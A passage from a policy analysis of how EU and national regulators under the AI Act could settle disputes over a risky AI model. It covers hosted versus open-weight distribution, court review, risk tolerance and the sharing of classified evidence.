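### Whether a country can confine the remedy to its own territory

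Microsoft could sell the streaming rights to its games separately for Europe and the rest of the world. An aviation authority can close its own airspace, and Tesla can switch on a feature in one country and leave it off in another. Whether an AI developer can also treat jurisdictions differently depends on how it distributes the model.

A developer that keeps the model on its own computers and lets users reach it over the internet can refuse requests from a particular country, as OpenAI did in Italy in 2023. The block is imperfect, since users can disguise their location with a virtual private network, and companies abroad may sell products built on the same model. But the developer still controls the only working copy, so it can close accounts, strengthen the safeguards for everyone on the same day, and restore access just as quickly if authority B turns out to be right.

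A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this control. Anyone can copy the file, run it on their own computers and train away its safeguards. Authority A could forbid local companies to offer products built on the model, and most of them would comply, but criminals would keep their copies. The Commission could ask the developer for a recall under Article 93, but the developer could take down only the copy on its own website.

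The amending regulation's new rules on sexual images reflect this difference. According to its preamble, providers that keep "effective control" of a system, for instance through a web interface, may be expected to follow up and report misuse. Other providers must also correct failures of their safeguards, but only as far as is reasonable given how they released the system, including whether it was open source. It is sensible to require less of a company that can do less, but people in authority A's country remain exposed.

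Even the fastest procedure in the table therefore comes too late if it starts after a model's weights are published. A restriction can still slow the model's spread into ordinary products, which matters for harms from everyday use. It does little against a few determined attackers, who need only one copy.

If authority A blocks a hosted model that authority B allows, attackers in B's country could still use it against A's country, even if the block worked perfectly.

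### Whether courts can review the result

A developer can challenge the AI Office's decisions in the EU courts. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase fines over chatbots and other systems under the AI Office's supervision. National judges have a much smaller role. If the AI Office needs a judge's permission to search a company's premises, the judge may check that the search is not arbitrary or excessive, but may not question whether the investigation is necessary.

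Courts changed the outcome in several of the earlier cases, though usually years afterwards, as with Italy's fine on OpenAI. Regulators can learn from such judgments what they may do in the next case, but the judgments come too late to protect anyone from a model that its developer will replace in three months.

The developer can go to court more easily than authority A can. If the AI Office refuses to open a case, A's government may have no decision that a court will review. A's government has a better chance if the AI Office opens proceedings and then drops them, because both the amended Act and the rules on models require a formal decision to close a case. Before closing a case about a model, the Commission must hear a company that built a product on the model and then complained about the model, but the rules give no such right to a national authority whose request led to the case.

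Without an arbiter, each country's courts review that country's own regulatory authority. The developer might persuade a judge in A's country that the ban was excessive, but the judgment would have no effect on authority B.

### Disputes of fact and disputes about risk

Part of the hypothetical dispute might disappear once A and B compared their methods, for instance if only A had tested the model with its safeguards switched off. A body with full access could test the model with safeguards on and off, and establish within weeks how much of the disagreement this explained. Central testing therefore suits disputes of fact, provided that the body has enough skilled staff.

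Voting is a poor way to settle disagreements about what a model can do, because twenty-seven regulators can't discover by majority whether a model writes attack software that works. They can usefully vote on the standard of proof, meaning how much evidence an authority should need before it restricts a model. Mediation could work better than a vote on factual disagreements, since a mediator could persuade A and B to run one joint test and agree beforehand on what would count as serious help. But the Romanian bank dispute suggests that an arbiter without evidence of its own may only be able to order more analysis.

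Suppose both authorities accept the joint test's finding that amateurs break into a poorly protected network in one attempt out of ten with the model's help, and in one out of fifty without it. Authority A finds the added risk intolerable. Authority B would accept it because the same ability helps security staff find weaknesses before criminals do. Further tests could refine the numbers, but the authorities could still disagree about whether the benefit justifies the risk.

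A vote or a central decision can end this kind of dispute, and it matters a great deal who decides. Data protection regulators vote as independent officials whom citizens can't remove. Governments vote on Tesla's driving software. Elected governments have a better claim than these officials do to decide how much danger people should accept, although they may trade their votes for favours elsewhere. Under the AI Act, the Commission decides about models without a vote by regulators or governments.

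Article 82 of the Act treats whether a system's risk is acceptable as a separate question from whether the system complies, but it applies only to high-risk systems. Authority A therefore could not use it to argue that the model was too dangerous even though its developer had done everything the law required.

The best argument for letting each country decide how much risk to accept is that the people who live with the danger and enjoy the benefits should choose the balance, through a government they can vote out. Countries also differ in how well their hospitals and power companies can defend themselves, so a model that is tolerable in one may be too dangerous in another. Separate decisions also produce evidence. The Netherlands accepted Tesla's software early, and more hesitant countries could study what happened on Dutch roads. A single decision for all countries allows no such comparison,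 and any mistake in it affects all of them at once.

The best reply also appeals to self-government. If someone in B's country uses the model to attack a hospital in A's, patients there suffer from a risk their own government rejected, and they can't vote out the government that accepted it. This reply is convincing for cyberattacks and biological weapons, but much weaker for a chatbot that gives teenagers bad advice or a tool that ranks job applicants, because most of that harm stays in the country that allowed the product.

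Cross-border harm is a reason for the two regulators to decide together, but it does not show that the stricter one should prevail. If the stricter regulator's view applied everywhere, security staff in the other country would lose a tool they value because of a choice made by a government they did not elect. The two regulators could still agree to accept the risk.

### Evidence that authorities can't share

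Authority A may be unable to show its best evidence to the body that decides. Suppose its country's intelligence service found that the model can exploit a flaw in radios that the army still uses. Disclosing the finding would prove the danger but also reveal the flaw. Under the EU treaties, a member state can withhold information if disclosure would harm its essential security interests. The AI Office might then see only A's published tests, which could look no stronger than B's.

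The AI Act includes rules to make sharing information safer. *Article 78* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires authorities to protect source code and other trade secrets, national security interests and classified information, while still allowing them to exchange information and warnings within the EU. These rules reduce the risk of a leak, but they don't oblige a government to hand over a military secret.

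The developer's right to defend itself could also expose authority A's secret. Before the Commission fines a developer over a model, it must set out its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It must also give the developer every document it cites, with secrets removed. It will normally let a few named outside lawyers and technical experts see the full file on the developer's behalf. It can withhold a document in exceptional circumstances, and correspondence from national authorities is generally exempt from disclosure. But the Commission may still disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement. The more important authority A's secret is to the case, the more likely the Commission is to want to use it.

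Company secrets cause a similar problem in the other direction. When the AI Office investigates a developer's own chatbot at authority A's request, it must report major developments and the outcome "without disclosing any confidential information". If the Office concluded that the chatbot was safe because of a secret filter, A might learn the result but not the reason. A could not then check whether the filter blocked the attacks A had found, and might reasonably continue to disagree.

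Even on the scientific panel, only the expert leading a task and two others may see confidential documents obtained from a developer, and only for a limited time. An alert to the AI Office needs the votes of 31 of the 60 members, so at least 28 of those 31 would have to rely on their colleagues' account of the documents. A board of 27 national regulators would have much the same problem with a classified test report, because each additional reader adds to the risk of a leak.

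A decision-maker that can run its own tests can partly avoid this problem. Authority A could tell the AI Office which weakness to look for without handing over the intelligence report. The AI Office could reproduce the result using its own access to the model, with the developer's logs switched off so that the company did not learn what was being tested. It could then put its own result in the file in place of A's. This would not work if the description of the weakness were the secret, as it might be with the army's radios.

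Sharing information is even harder outside the EU. The Commission and member states may exchange confidential information with a foreign regulator only if they have an agreement with it that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Without one, European and British testers could examine the same model but be unable to compare their results in detail. A regulator could also restrict a model on secret evidence without having to convince regulators abroad, who could not tell whether it had found a real danger or was protecting a local competitor.
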